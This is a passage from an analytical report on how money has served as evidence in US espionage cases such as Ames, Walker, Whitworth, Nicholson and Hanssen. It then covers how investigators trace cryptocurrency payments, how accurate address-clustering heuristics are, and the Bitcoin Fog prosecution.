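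The FBI shares the blame, although it did not hear about Ames's finances until 1991. Its task force had investigated the loss of two FBI sources in 1986 and 1987. Members realised that as many as 250 employees in the Washington field office probably knew about the cases, but they did not check any of them for sudden wealth. (Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who was also selling secrets to Moscow, was not caught until 2001.) The FBI disbanded the task force and did not press the CIA for a joint investigation, even after learning that the CIA had suffered far greater losses.

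The CIA's inspector general called the agencies' joint investigation a model of cooperation, but the Justice Department's inspector general found that the two FBI members of the joint team sent their supervisor only three written reports in two years. A squad of agents waiting to investigate the team's suspects had largely disbanded by the time the final report arrived in March 1993. Meanwhile, Ames had met a KGB officer in Caracas in October 1992 and afterwards made 12 cash deposits totalling $86,700.

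A financial inquiry could not realistically have prevented the worst of the damage, because Ames handed over the names of the most important sources on 13 June 1985, only 26 days after the first matching deposit. A prompt inquiry might still have ended his spying before or during his three years in Rome, where he carried shopping bags full of classified documents out of the office.

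## Payments as evidence in other Cold War and 1990s cases

Aldrich Ames drew attention because of his money. In most other American cases of the 1980s and 1990s, a relative, a defector or a polygraph test supplied the first lead. Investigators then used financial records to show when payments arrived, to support a witness and sometimes to add a tax charge.

### John Walker and his former wife

John Walker, the Navy radioman whose arrest led to the founding of PERSEREC, received about $1 million from the KGB over roughly 17 years. The FBI learned of him in November 1984, when his former wife, Barbara, called its Boston office. She had known about the spying almost from the start and had gone with him on some of his missions. *Windflyer* (Andress and Batvinis, 2015) gives an account of the case by an agent who worked on it.

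Walker's spending may have helped prompt the call. According to Crime Library's *Family of Spies*, Barbara, who was poor, visited Norfolk, Virginia, in July 1984 and found that he had a house, a detective business, an aeroplane and a houseboat. She demanded $10,000 and he refused.

Her grievance and the sums she mentioned both gave the FBI reason to doubt her. She said Walker had once collected $35,000 from a dead drop, an amount agents thought too large to be credible, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). Most recruits earn less, but Walker was selling the keys to naval codes. He later testified that he had passed a single Soviet payment of $100,000 to one accomplice.

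After Barbara and her daughter Laura passed polygraph tests, agents searched all the surviving bank records of Walker and his brother Arthur for unusual cash deposits and compared them with foreign travel. This was in spring 1985, seven years before anyone compared Ames's deposits with the dates of his lunches. Andress and Batvinis mention no match that moved the case forward.

Walker's two businesses, a detective agency and a firm that searched rooms for listening devices, complicated the inquiry because either could plausibly explain irregular income. Agents also ruled out following him or questioning people in the area because of his professional contacts and his relationship with a local police officer. They relied instead on a wiretap, which a court approved in April although the FBI had no evidence of recent spying.

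### The failed exchange of May 1985

On 16 May agents heard Walker tell his mother that he would miss his favourite aunt's funeral because he had something to do that weekend. On Sunday 19 May they followed him towards Washington by car and plane. They lost him for several hours, then found 129 stolen Navy documents in a package he had left beside a road in rural Maryland. They arrested him at a motel early the next morning.

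Agents saw a Soviet diplomat, Aleksey Tkachenko, near the site, but he apparently noticed the surveillance and neither collected the documents nor left any cash. Walker had been expecting $200,000, according to Crime Library. The prosecution had the secrets but not the payment, which made its case much stronger than the payment alone would have. Prosecutors would have had to show what the cash was for, whereas the package of secrets also held Walker's letter to his Soviet contact.

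LaFraniere and Marcus (1985) reported in *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* that Walker's net worth at his arrest was $174,785, about a sixth of what the KGB is thought to have paid him. The IRS demanded $252,487 in back taxes, interest and penalties for the years since 1979 and placed liens on his property. According to a counterintelligence history from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a grand jury later looked for up to $1 million that he might have hidden. He may have spent much of the KGB's money.

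The amounts Walker received are uncertain. He testified that the Soviets gave him $1,000 or $2,000 at their first meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Had 'Larceny in His Heart,' Walker Says*, while ODNI's history gives $2,000 or $3,000. ODNI also reports that Walker paid his brother Arthur $12,000 for two documents and his son Michael $1,000.

### Jerry Whitworth's cash in court

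Walker pleaded guilty in October 1985 and agreed to testify against Jerry Whitworth, the Navy friend he had recruited in 1974. Whitworth stole codes and messages, Walker passed them to the Soviets, and they split the proceeds. Judge Boochever's 1988 appeal opinion in *United States v. Whitworth* describes the payments.

| Period | Paid to Whitworth |
|---|---|
| February 1975, as an inducement | $4,000 |
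| First delivery, April 1976 | $18,000 |
| USS *Constellation*, 1976–1978 | $76,000 |
| USS *Niagara Falls*, 1978–1979 | $24,000 |
| Alameda Naval Air Station, 1980–1982 | $210,000 |
| **Total** | **$332,000** |

These figures depended heavily on Walker, a confessed spy who was helping prosecutors under a plea agreement. IRS agents provided a check that did not depend on his honesty. They calculated that from 1979 to 1984 Whitworth spent at least $138,465 more than he and his wife earned lawfully, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Spy Trial Focuses In on Money*. Walker's account put Whitworth's payments in those years at between $210,000 and $234,000, depending on how much of the *Niagara Falls* money arrived in 1978. The excess spending was roughly 60% of that amount or a little more. This makes it unlikely that Walker invented all the payments, though it does not confirm each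 one.

Whitworth mostly spent cash, which should have left few records, but he kept the receipts at his mobile home. Agents also found records of 42 bank accounts and 44 credit card accounts. More than 50 shop assistants, investment staff and others described his purchases, which included a $20,000 computer system and a $954 cockatoo. He left all but $4,355 of the $105,342 he earned in those six years in savings accounts. A bank employee might have thought he was just a careful saver, but an investigator would want to know how he was covering his living expenses.

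Some witnesses remembered him paying with $50 bills, which the Soviets often used. This fit Walker's account, but many people who were not spies also carried $50 bills.

Whitworth had told people he was a successful investor, but IRS agents testified that he had lost nearly $30,000 on investments. This ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation for his money. Prosecutors also played a tape on which he advised a friend to spend money in cash and not tell the IRS. The tape was useful evidence that the omissions from his tax returns were deliberate.

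### Why prosecutors add tax charges

Whitworth faced eight espionage counts and five tax counts: four for false returns covering 1979 to 1982, and one for conspiring to defraud the government. The jury convicted him on all the tax counts and seven of the espionage counts.

To prove that a suspected spy filed a false tax return, prosecutors have to show that he signed a return he did not believe to be true on some important point. They can usually do this without revealing classified information. They also avoid the hardest questions in an espionage case, because they do not have to show that the money came from Moscow or that the defendant meant to harm the United States.

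The tax charge also limits the defendant's choice of defence. If he says the cash came from drug dealing, he may weaken the espionage case, but he admits to unreported income. Whitworth's defence was that he had not known the Soviet Union was the buyer, which did not explain the unreported income. On appeal he did not dispute that there was enough evidence to convict him of the tax offences.

Whitworth objected to facing both sets of charges in one trial, saying he wanted to testify about the espionage but stay silent about his taxes. Boochever rejected the argument, partly because the same money was at issue in both and the false returns had helped conceal the spying. He also thought that questions about unreported cash would not have undermined Whitworth's defence. The ruling was reasonable, but in a joint trial, evidence of expensive dinners and hired Rolls-Royces may make jurors dislike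 a defendant without showing who paid him.

Tax offences carry much lighter sentences than espionage. Whitworth received three years for each false return and 180 years for each espionage count, with some sentences running concurrently, for a combined term of 365 years. The appeals court found that two of his four $100,000 tax fines exceeded the legal limit of $5,000. A tax conviction therefore matters mainly if the defendant is acquitted of espionage. Prosecutors can also give up tax charges in a plea bargain, as they did with Walker, who faced none.

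### Harold Nicholson's trips and deposits

Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, is the closest parallel to Ames. The first lead came from routine polygraph tests in October 1995, when a computerised review gave a 97% probability that he was deceptive about contact with a foreign intelligence service. The FBI then examined his travel and financial records. The affidavit released by the Department of Justice (1996) describes unexplained money after one authorised meeting in Malaysia and four private trips abroad.

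| Meeting or trip | Unexplained money | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, June 1994 | $12,000 | A wire transfer the day after he met a Russian officer |
| Asia, December 1994 | $28,019 | Some during the trip, the rest the day after he got home |
| Kuala Lumpur, June–July 1995 | $23,815 | From four days after he arrived |
| Thailand, December 1995 | $26,900 | From four days after he got home |
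| Singapore, June–July 1996 | About $31,000 | From the morning after he met Russians |

The total is about $122,000, close to the $120,000 that officials announced. Nicholson spent much of this money on debts and purchases, although the officials' press release called it bank deposits. On the last day of 1994, for instance, he took 130 $100 bills to his credit union, repaid a $3,000 loan and put about $10,000 towards a credit card balance. The 1996 figure includes $12,377.50 in cash for his son's car. The total for the trip to Thailand is doubtful because the individual transactions listed for it add up to only $21,500.

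As with Ames, the dates alone are weak evidence, because the FBI counted money that reached Nicholson's accounts as much as five weeks after he came home. The amounts are stronger evidence. The unexplained money came to more than a year and a half of his highest salary, about $73,000 before tax. His 1995 financial statement to the CIA listed no outside income that could account for it, and his tax returns did not appear to declare it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Russian Spy Denied Bail*, prosecutors later revealed a Swiss account containing $61,000 that he had also left off his disclosure forms.

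In Singapore, investigators had surveillance as well as records. On 27 June 1996 a team watched Nicholson put his camera bag in the boot of a car registered to the Russian embassy and get into the car. The next morning he paid $8,300 in cash towards his American Express bill. Nobody saw the Russians give him money, but the sequence was much harder to explain than a deposit some weeks after a holiday.

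The FBI still collected evidence about the secrets. Agents recovered classified files from his laptop, intercepted postcards to his handlers and filmed him photographing documents under his desk. They arrested him in November 1996, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Russia had paid him $300,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-Spy Accused of Espionage From Prison* (2010), so the payments in the affidavit were about 40% of the total.

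### The son who collected his father's money

From prison, Nicholson sent his son Nathaniel to collect more money. Between 2006 and 2008, Nathaniel met Russian officers in the United States, Mexico, Peru and Cyprus and brought back about $47,000 in cash. The Moscow Times reports that Nicholson arranged this even though the CIA read his letters, monitored his calls and approved his visitors throughout his imprisonment.

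Nathaniel pleaded guilty in 2009 to conspiring to act as a foreign agent and to launder money, and his father pleaded guilty to the same offences in 2010. The money was largely a reward for old secrets, so for the laundering charge prosecutors could treat it as proceeds of the father's original espionage. They did not have to show that the son had sold anything new.

### Four other cases

The financial evidence varied widely in the cases of four other spies. The totals for the first three are approximate.

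| Spy | First lead | Total paid | Form of payment | Role of the financial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Pelton, former National Security Agency employee, arrested 1985 | A KGB defector | About $35,000 | Cash | Minor: his earlier bankruptcy suggested a motive, but recorded calls and his own admissions proved the case |
| Jonathan Pollard, Navy analyst who spied for Israel, arrested 1985 | A colleague who saw him removing documents | About $50,000, with more promised | Regular cash, jewellery and travel | Used at sentencing to dispute that he had acted from loyalty alone |
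| Larry Wu-tai Chin, former CIA translator who spied for China, arrested 1985 | A source in Chinese intelligence | About $180,000, possibly much more | Money received abroad, some of it banked in Hong Kong | Supported convictions for tax offences and undeclared foreign accounts |
| Earl Pitts, FBI agent who spied for Moscow, arrested 1996 | A former Soviet diplomat who cooperated with the FBI | Over $224,000, including more than $100,000 held in Russia | Cash and a reserve account | Linked deposits to trips and supported an undercover operation |

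The analysis of Pitts's finances was better designed than that of Nicholson's in one respect, because the affidavit for *United States v. Earl Edwin Pitts* (Lambert, 1996) compared Pitts's banking during the suspected spying with his habits before and afterwards. From 1987 to 1992 Pitts received $124,224.66 that the FBI could not explain. He deposited it in many small sums, none above $1,100, but groups of deposits and money order purchases followed his trips to New York, where he had met the KGB.

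The FBI did not think this was enough. In August 1995 it sent the former diplomat to Pitts's home with an undercover officer posing as a Russian. Pitts accepted $15,000 that day and $65,000 in all, and he talked about payments he had received earlier. Agents had recorded the serial numbers of the first banknotes and later found matching ones in envelopes in his office. Unlike with an old cash deposit, the FBI knew where this money came from and had a record of what it was for. The money proved what he was willing to do in 1995 for people he believed were Russians, and his statements about a "reserve" helped to prove his earlier work for Moscow.

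### Proving who paid, and for what

The main espionage law requires proof that the defendant gave defence information to a foreign government, or tried or conspired to do so. He must also have intended, or had reason to believe, that it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Payment is not part of the offence, so prosecutors who rely on money to prove the case must connect it to a foreign power and then to the secrets. Bank records seldom establish either connection.

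Whitworth's lawyers disputed the first connection. His cash came from Walker, an American friend. Walker testified that he had never told Whitworth the buyer was the Soviet Union and had suggested others, such as Israel or organised crime. Because the indictment named the Soviet Union, the trial judge required proof that Whitworth had intended to help that country specifically. Prosecutors asked the appeals court to intervene and lost.

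Analysis of Whitworth's spending could not have proved that he knew the spy ring's material was going to the USSR, but he had admitted learning this in anonymous letters to the FBI in 1984. Writing as "RUS", he also offered to expose the ring. He sent the first letter about three weeks after hearing that the Soviets would not pay him for his latest delivery. His lawyer eventually conceded that Whitworth wrote the letters.

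The defence also attacked Walker's honesty. His former business partner called him a habitual liar and testified that Walker had said he would "make up stories" implicating Whitworth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Friend of Walker Calls Him a Habitual Liar*. The jury deliberated for ten days and reached no verdict on one espionage count, so it may have taken some of this seriously. But the receipts, the letters and Whitworth's fingerprints on items in Walker's house did not depend on Walker's word.

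Whitworth had a stronger objection to one account of his wealth. A friend in Honolulu had told the FBI that Whitworth owned a sailboat with "the latest gadgets", and agents repeated this when they applied for search warrants. Whitworth said he had never owned a sailboat. The courts assumed for the sake of argument that the statement was false, but upheld the warrants because the other evidence was sufficient. The same mistake could have been serious in a case that depended on affluence alone.

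Chin told jurors that he had wanted to improve relations between China and the United States, but even a good motive would not excuse handing over secrets or explain his undeclared accounts. The jurors convicted him on every count.

Richard Craig Smith, a former Army intelligence officer, had the most successful defence. He admitted taking $11,000 from a Soviet officer in Tokyo, so prosecutors did not have to trace the money or prove that it came from a foreign power. Smith said he had been working for the CIA and accepted the payment as part of an operation. *The Spy Who Was Left Out in the Cold* describes his five-day trial in Alexandria, Virginia, which ended in his acquittal by the jury on 11 April 1986.

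## Paid spies whose money did not give them away

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. He put much of the cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. An investigator could have compared his deposits with his salary, as the CIA eventually did with Aldrich Ames, but nobody tried. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest public account of that failure.

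### Hanssen's payments

Hanssen first spied for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which paid him at least $21,000 between 1979 and 1981. He volunteered to the KGB in October 1985, broke off contact in December 1991 and returned to its Russian successor, the SVR, in 1999. Two days before Hanssen's arrest in February 2001, Pluta, the FBI agent in charge of the case, swore the *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, which put the payments since 1985 at more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds. Pluta had access to KGB files and could list the payments one by one.

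| Period | Cash Hanssen collected | Other payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | $60,000 | – |
| 1987–88 | $115,000 | Two diamonds worth $42,468; $150,000 credited in Moscow |
| 1989 | $171,000 | A diamond worth $11,700; $50,000 credited in Moscow |
| 1990 | $115,000 | – |
| 1991 | $76,000 | – |
| 1999 | $50,000 | – |

Hanssen received $587,000 in cash, some of it in exchange for two of the three diamonds. The diamond he kept brings the total to about $605,000.

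His colleagues saw no sign of this money. He had six children, went to Mass every day and did not spend ostentatiously. He hid cash at home in a gym bag, which sometimes held up to $100,000.

He spent KGB money freely on an addition to his house, cars, private school fees and a loan to his brother-in-law. In late 1989 he began a year-long relationship with a stripper. He bought her a Mercedes, gave her an American Express card and paid for her to join him on an official trip to Hong Kong. When he needed to explain his spending, he invented stories about family wealth and successful investments.

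### The cash in the dresser drawer

In August 1990 Mark Wauck, Hanssen's brother-in-law and a fellow FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He reported this and other incidents he found suspicious to a supervisor in the Chicago office, who dismissed his concerns.

The two men remember the conversation differently, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. No FBI policy required the supervisor to pass the information on, and no central office collected such reports.

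Many households keep some cash, so the $5,000 Hanssen's wife found in a drawer was weak evidence alone. It was worth checking because Hanssen worked on Soviet counterintelligence and the FBI had been losing Soviet sources since 1985. By the time she found it, he had collected $421,000 in cash from the KGB, so the money in the drawer was only about 1% of the total.

An inquiry in 1990 would have come too late for the sources he betrayed in his first two months with the KGB. It might still have prevented another 16 months of spying, during which he collected another $116,000, and his return to spying in 1999.

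### What a financial check could have found

The FBI never asked Hanssen to complete a financial disclosure form, although President Clinton's 1995 order had introduced such forms for employees with the most sensitive access. The FBI reinvestigated his background only once, in 1996. The main investigators did not see his credit reports or interview him, and the FBI later admitted that it had left several "red flags" unresolved.

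The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General thought Hanssen would have found it hard to invent an innocent explanation for his cash deposits. It recommended an annual form covering every account held by an employee or their immediate family. Analysts would look for unusual changes in assets and cash flow, and for extraordinary debt. If such a form had been required in the late 1980s, Hanssen would have had to declare his savings account or lie about it.

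A check of Hanssen's accounts would not have found the cash in the gym bag. The result would also have depended on when investigators looked, because Moscow was not paying him in the mid-1990s but his mother gave him more than $94,000 in those years. An investigator who compared his spending with his salary during the 1996 review might have found a large gap, traced it to her and cleared him.

The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000, after receiving information that he was a Russian spy. To show that he was the KGB's unnamed source, Pluta relied on evidence that did not depend on Hanssen's bank balance: fingerprints, a recorded telephone call, letters on a memory card and his searches of FBI files for his own name.

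### When there is little to find

Hanssen's bank deposits went unnoticed because nobody looked. In other situations, even a careful investigator may find little.

If a recruit barely spends the money, colleagues and neighbours have nothing to notice. One documented example is the cash Hanssen kept in a gym bag, although he spent freely at other times.

Money that a sponsor holds for a spy leaves no record in the spy's own country. The KGB credited Hanssen with $200,000 in a Moscow bank between 1987 and 1989 and told him it would earn 6–7% interest. At that rate it would have grown to between $390,000 and $430,000 by 1999, but that year the SVR told him he had about $800,000. Either the Russians had made other deposits or the figure was just a promise. Hanssen suspected it was a promise, and wrote that the money was not really put away for him "except in some vague accounting sense".

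A recruit who spends the money on debts and ordinary bills may not look any richer. By 1999 Hanssen was near the top of the FBI pay scale but had credit card debts, car loans, bank loans and school fees. He said he wanted about $100,000 from the Russians to stabilise his finances, and they paid him $50,000 that August. It is not clear exactly how he used it. An investigator with full records can still detect such payments, as the FBI did when it examined Harold Nicholson's loan repayments.

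Some spies have no secret income. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba from 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She thought US policy in Latin America was unjust. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), she said she would have rejected any offer of pay. The inspectors found no credible evidence of payments close to those that Ames and Hanssen received, but this does not rule out smaller payments.

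Montes lived frugally and owned one modest condominium. In a 1991 background review, she reported that she had paid off a debt to her university, which would normally count in her favour. Investigators found that she had misreported part of her past on her job application, but the agency renewed her access to secrets. More thorough financial checks would probably have made her look even safer.

Her spying left other traces. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague, and for years she met her handlers in Washington every two or three weeks. ClearanceJobs reports that investigators eventually connected her to an existing lead through a Toshiba laptop.

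Spies like Montes may be a growing share of the total. Herbig found that money motivated 28% of Americans who began spying since 1990, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s. These figures come from a stricter count than the one that puts the overall share at two-thirds.

### The spies nobody caught

A Defense Department counterintelligence official told the inspectors in the Montes case, "We only really catch the dumb spies." That is an exaggeration, but the public record consists almost entirely of people who were found out. If lavish spending makes a spy easier to catch, big spenders will be more common among known spies than among all spies.

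Suppose the authorities have caught 20 paid spies, of whom 18 spent freely and two saved their money. Two other spenders have not been caught. The number of savers who have not been caught is unknown, so the table shows three possibilities. All the numbers are invented.

| Caught spenders | Caught savers | Undetected spenders | Undetected savers | All paid spies | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
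| 18 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 91% |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 40 | 50% |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | 178 | 200 | 10% |

The authorities know about the same 20 people in every row, so they cannot tell which row is true. The 18 caught spenders do not show that financial checks catch 90% of paid spies. Some of the 18 may not have been caught through their money.

Cases that began with a non-financial lead partly solve this problem, because a defector who has seen a list of paid agents can name savers as easily as spenders. Hanssen, Nicholson and Earl Pitts all came under suspicion for reasons other than money, and all had put unexplained cash into financial accounts. This suggests that some undetected spies have probably done the same. But three cases are too few to estimate how many, and defectors may be more likely to know about important, well-paid agents.

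### Do limits on spending deter spies?

Financial monitoring might be useful even if it catches few spies. Money becomes a weaker reason to spy if a handler has to keep payments small or a recruit is afraid to spend them.

Hanssen's letters offer some support for this. In November 1985 he told the KGB that he had little use for more than $100,000, because he could not easily spend, store or invest it without setting off "drug money" alarms. He asked for diamonds instead, but later returned two of them for cash. In 2000 the SVR told him that sending money to Zurich was very risky because it could no longer hide where the money came from.

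The Moscow account, from which he never collected anything, was also worth much less to him than its stated $800,000. If he saw an even chance that Russia would honour its promise and, separately, an even chance that he would ever be able to collect, the account's expected value to him would be $200,000, and less still because he had to wait.

These difficulties did not stop Hanssen, who said that $100,000 was enough but then accepted almost six times as much in cash. Ames was even less restrained, spending more than four times his take-home pay. The inspectors said Hanssen was motivated by an obsession with espionage and a desire for recognition as well as by money.

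Recruits may also value money for reasons other than what it can buy. Viktor Cherkashin, a senior KGB officer in Washington, suggested that payments affected how Ames felt about himself "even if he could spend only a small portion", according to a book page reproduced by Epstein Exposed. Ames was able to spend his money, so he is a poor example, but the point may hold for other spies. Limits on spending would make no difference to someone like Montes.

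The known cases probably understate deterrence because they leave out people who decided not to spy. They show that limits on spending affected how Hanssen wanted to be paid, but not that such limits kept anyone from spying.

Hanssen told the inspectors that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. He was a convicted spy speaking after the fact, so his claim deserves some caution, but it fits his behaviour. He worried about alarms at banks, yet felt safe depositing KGB cash near his office because the FBI had never asked about his accounts.

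## Tracing cryptocurrency payments

Robert Hanssen's cash left no public record between the KGB and his savings account. If the KGB had paid him in bitcoin, anyone could have seen the transfers, but not whose money it was. Investigators use blockchain analysis, which combines the public ledger with outside information, to work out who controls cryptocurrency addresses and where the funds went.

### From an address to a name

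A trace begins with an address that investigators have already linked to someone. They may find it on a seized phone, get it from an informant or learn it by making an undercover payment. They then look for other addresses that seem to have the same owner.

Next they try to label each group of addresses. A court file, a forum post or a test purchase may show that one address belongs to a particular exchange, and investigators then apply that label to the whole group. Tracing firms, led by Chainalysis with its Reactor software, sell access to large collections of labels. These collections have gaps. BlockSec, another tracing firm, acknowledges in its *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) that it cannot always classify money that flows to an unlabelled owner.

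Investigators follow the funds to a service that holds identity records, usually an exchange. The trail on the ledger normally ends there, because exchanges pool their customers' money and may pay one customer's withdrawal with coins that another deposited. Investigators give the exchange the deposit address, amount and time, and use a subpoena or similar power to get the customer's name.

Investigators can also trace payments backwards. *Watch Your Back* (2022) describes an automated method that explores in both directions from known criminal addresses and finds connections that forward tracing misses. In an espionage case, investigators who found a recruit's deposit at an exchange could trace it back to the handler's wallet, then look for other people paid from it. They can seldom find a second recruit this way from a cash deposit.

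### The common-input rule

A bitcoin wallet holds separate sums, a bit like banknotes, instead of a single balance. To make a large payment, it may combine several of these sums as inputs to one transaction. Each input needs a signature made with the secret key for its address. The common-input rule is therefore to assume that all the addresses supplying inputs to a transaction have the same owner. If addresses A and B supply inputs to one transaction, and B and C supply inputs to a later one, all three go into one group.

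The rule fails when several people build a transaction together and each signs for their own input. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023) describes how people use these transactions, called CoinJoins, to make it harder to tell who paid whom. Researchers often remove CoinJoins before applying the rule, but if they miss one, they may treat a group of strangers as a single person.

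Correctly grouping addresses that are spent from together can still mislead, because an exchange holds the keys to its customers' deposits and the rule may identify the exchange without distinguishing its customers. The rule also misses addresses that an owner never spends from together.

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes KeyLinker, a stricter method that groups addresses only if they come from the same public key, the published counterpart of a secret key. Its links can be proved and it makes no false merges, but it finds fewer links because it works only where someone has used one key with several types of address.

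### The change-address rule

Bitcoin users have to spend each input whole. Someone with a single sum of $8,000 who wants to pay $5,000 sends $5,000 to the payee and the other $3,000 back to themselves, often at a new address that the wallet creates automatically. The ledger lists both outputs but does not mark which is the change.

*Tracking bitcoin users activity using community detection* (2017) describes a simple version of the change-address rule for transactions with exactly two outputs. If one receiving address is new to the ledger and the other is not, analysts treat the new one as the payer's change address.

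This version gives no answer if both addresses are new. If the payee uses a new address and the payer sends the change to an old one, it gives the wrong answer, and analysts add the payee's address to the payer's group. Other clues can help. For instance, a round amount is more likely to be the payment, and change tends to go to the same type of address as the inputs. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested a range of such clues against transactions whose change address the researchers knew. In 858,582 transactions, none of the clues identified a change address.

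One wrong link between addresses can group many unrelated users together. *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, a 2013 study by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, established much of this approach. The researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to learn which addresses each service used. An early version of their rule for identifying change addresses merged Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, with the drug market Silk Road and several unrelated businesses, and they had to tighten the rule to separate them.

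Neither rule helps much on ledgers such as Ethereum and Solana, which keep one balance per account, so an ordinary payment has a single sender and no change. This is a serious limitation because most stablecoins circulate on such ledgers. Analysts look for other patterns there, such as two accounts sending money to the same customer's deposit address at an exchange. These patterns can also mislead, because a shared service can connect people who have nothing to do with each other. For this reason, *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026), a study of traders on Solana, treats the "teams" it finds only as candidates.

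### Following $5,000 to an exchange

Suppose agents learn from a seized phone that a handler controls address A, which held $8,000 in bitcoin. The ledger shows $5,000 of it moving from A through addresses B, C and D to an exchange. This example ignores transaction fees.

| What the ledger records (certain) | What the agents infer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A sends $5,000 to B and $3,000 to Z | Z is the handler's change, and B belongs to the person paid | B has appeared on the ledger before and Z has not |
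| B sends $2,000 to C and $3,000 to D | B and C have the same owner | The two sums soon come back together |
| C and D jointly send $5,000 to X | C and D have the same owner | Common-input rule |
| X receives $5,000 | X is a customer's deposit address at an exchange | A tracing firm's label |

The transfers are certain because the network checked the signatures and published the results, but the agents could be wrong about any of the four inferences. If each is 90% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With seven such inferences, it would be below half.

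The exchange can quickly settle one of them by confirming that X is its address, which raises the figure to 73%. It can also name the customer. If that person is one of a few dozen employees who had access to a leaked document, the agents can be much more confident, because a mistaken trace would be unlikely to lead to one of those employees.

The consequences of an error depend on where it occurs. If the agents mistook the change for the payment, B belongs to the handler, and they may have found the handler's exchange account. If B's owner spent the money on a used car, C and D might belong to the seller, who knows nothing about the espionage but could describe the buyer.

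Multiplying the percentages gives only a rough guide, because a single unrecognised service that handles money for many people could make several of the inferences wrong at once. The 90% is also invented, and studies of real addresses suggest that no single figure would suit every case.

### Tests of accuracy

Good tests of address attribution are rare because researchers seldom know who owned an address. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) used records from three illicit services that police had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They compared each service's true addresses with those Chainalysis had attributed to it. Coverage ranged from about 25% to 95%, and fewer than 0.5% of the attributions were false positives. An investigator relying on these labels might well have missed payments to a service, but would rarely have linked a payment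 to the wrong one.

Three services are a small sample. In MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026), critics who contributed to a court brief about Chainalysis's tools also object that the firm already knew about all three. Chainalysis may do worse on services that nobody has seized.

The critics ran a much harsher test of the common-input rule. They took transactions from ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum, and converted them into equivalent joint bitcoin transactions. The false positive rate was at least 7% in every pool and the false negative rate at least 18%. In four pools, both rates exceeded 50%. But the critics acknowledge that the rule's assumptions do not hold for Tornado Cash, so these results show how badly the rule can fail, not how often it fails in ordinary use. They argue more persuasively that an investigator looking at an unfamiliar service may not know whether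 the rule suits it.

The best recent test of the common-input rule used ordinary businesses. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on addresses that European cryptocurrency firms had to report by law. Among these addresses, the rule never merged two firms, and it linked 71% of the pairs that belonged to the same firm, though one large firm accounted for much of this success.

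The results were far worse when the researchers counted everything else in the groups. Precision, the share of the links the rule made that were correct, was 0.36. Recall, the share of the true links that it found, was 0.44. For some firms the rule failed almost completely. The true precision may be higher if the firms left some of their own addresses off the lists.

Müller and colleagues tested the rule alone, while Chainalysis adds other rules and its own research, so these figures do not contradict the Delft study's 0.5%. Neither result is a general error rate for blockchain analysis. A prosecutor would learn more by asking how the analyst made each link in the particular trace.

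Researchers are also trying to find false merges automatically. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a machine learning method that uses the wider pattern of transactions around each address to flag merges that seem suspicious. These flags could help an investigator decide which links to check by hand.

### The Bitcoin Fog prosecution

Most early American rulings on blockchain analysis concerned search warrants, according to *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*, an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Investigators need only probable cause for a warrant, but when expert evidence is offered at trial, the judge decides whether the expert used reliable methods.

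*United States v. Sterlingov* became the main test of that standard. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service that pooled users' bitcoin so that outsiders could not easily match deposits with withdrawals. The service handled about $336 million, according to The Rage, a financial privacy news site. An FBI analyst and a Chainalysis employee were due to testify using results from Reactor.

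Sterlingov's lawyer called the software "junk science". Accounting Today's *Wall Street backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial* reports that he argued Chainalysis could not state its error rate or point to peer-reviewed research showing that Reactor was accurate. The defence also wanted to examine the source code. The judge refused, according to TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, a commentary critical of the ruling.

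Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a rival of Chainalysis, was an expert for the defence. Fortune (2024) reports that she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. She thought investigators should use blockchain forensics only to generate leads, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis The Theranos of Blockchain Forensics*. But Mastercard, which owned CipherTrace, withdrew her testimony in February 2024 because the data she had relied on was also unverifiable, Fortune reports. The defence said the withdrawal proved its point about the whole field.

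Judge Randolph Moss held hearings on the experts in the summer of 2023 and explained in an opinion on 29 February 2024 why he allowed the Reactor evidence. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), he noted that the prosecution did not depend on that evidence alone. The government also had material found in Sterlingov's possession, posts on online forums, an analysis of internet addresses, and traces that did not use Reactor's groupings. A jury convicted Sterlingov in March, and he received a sentence of twelve and a half years.

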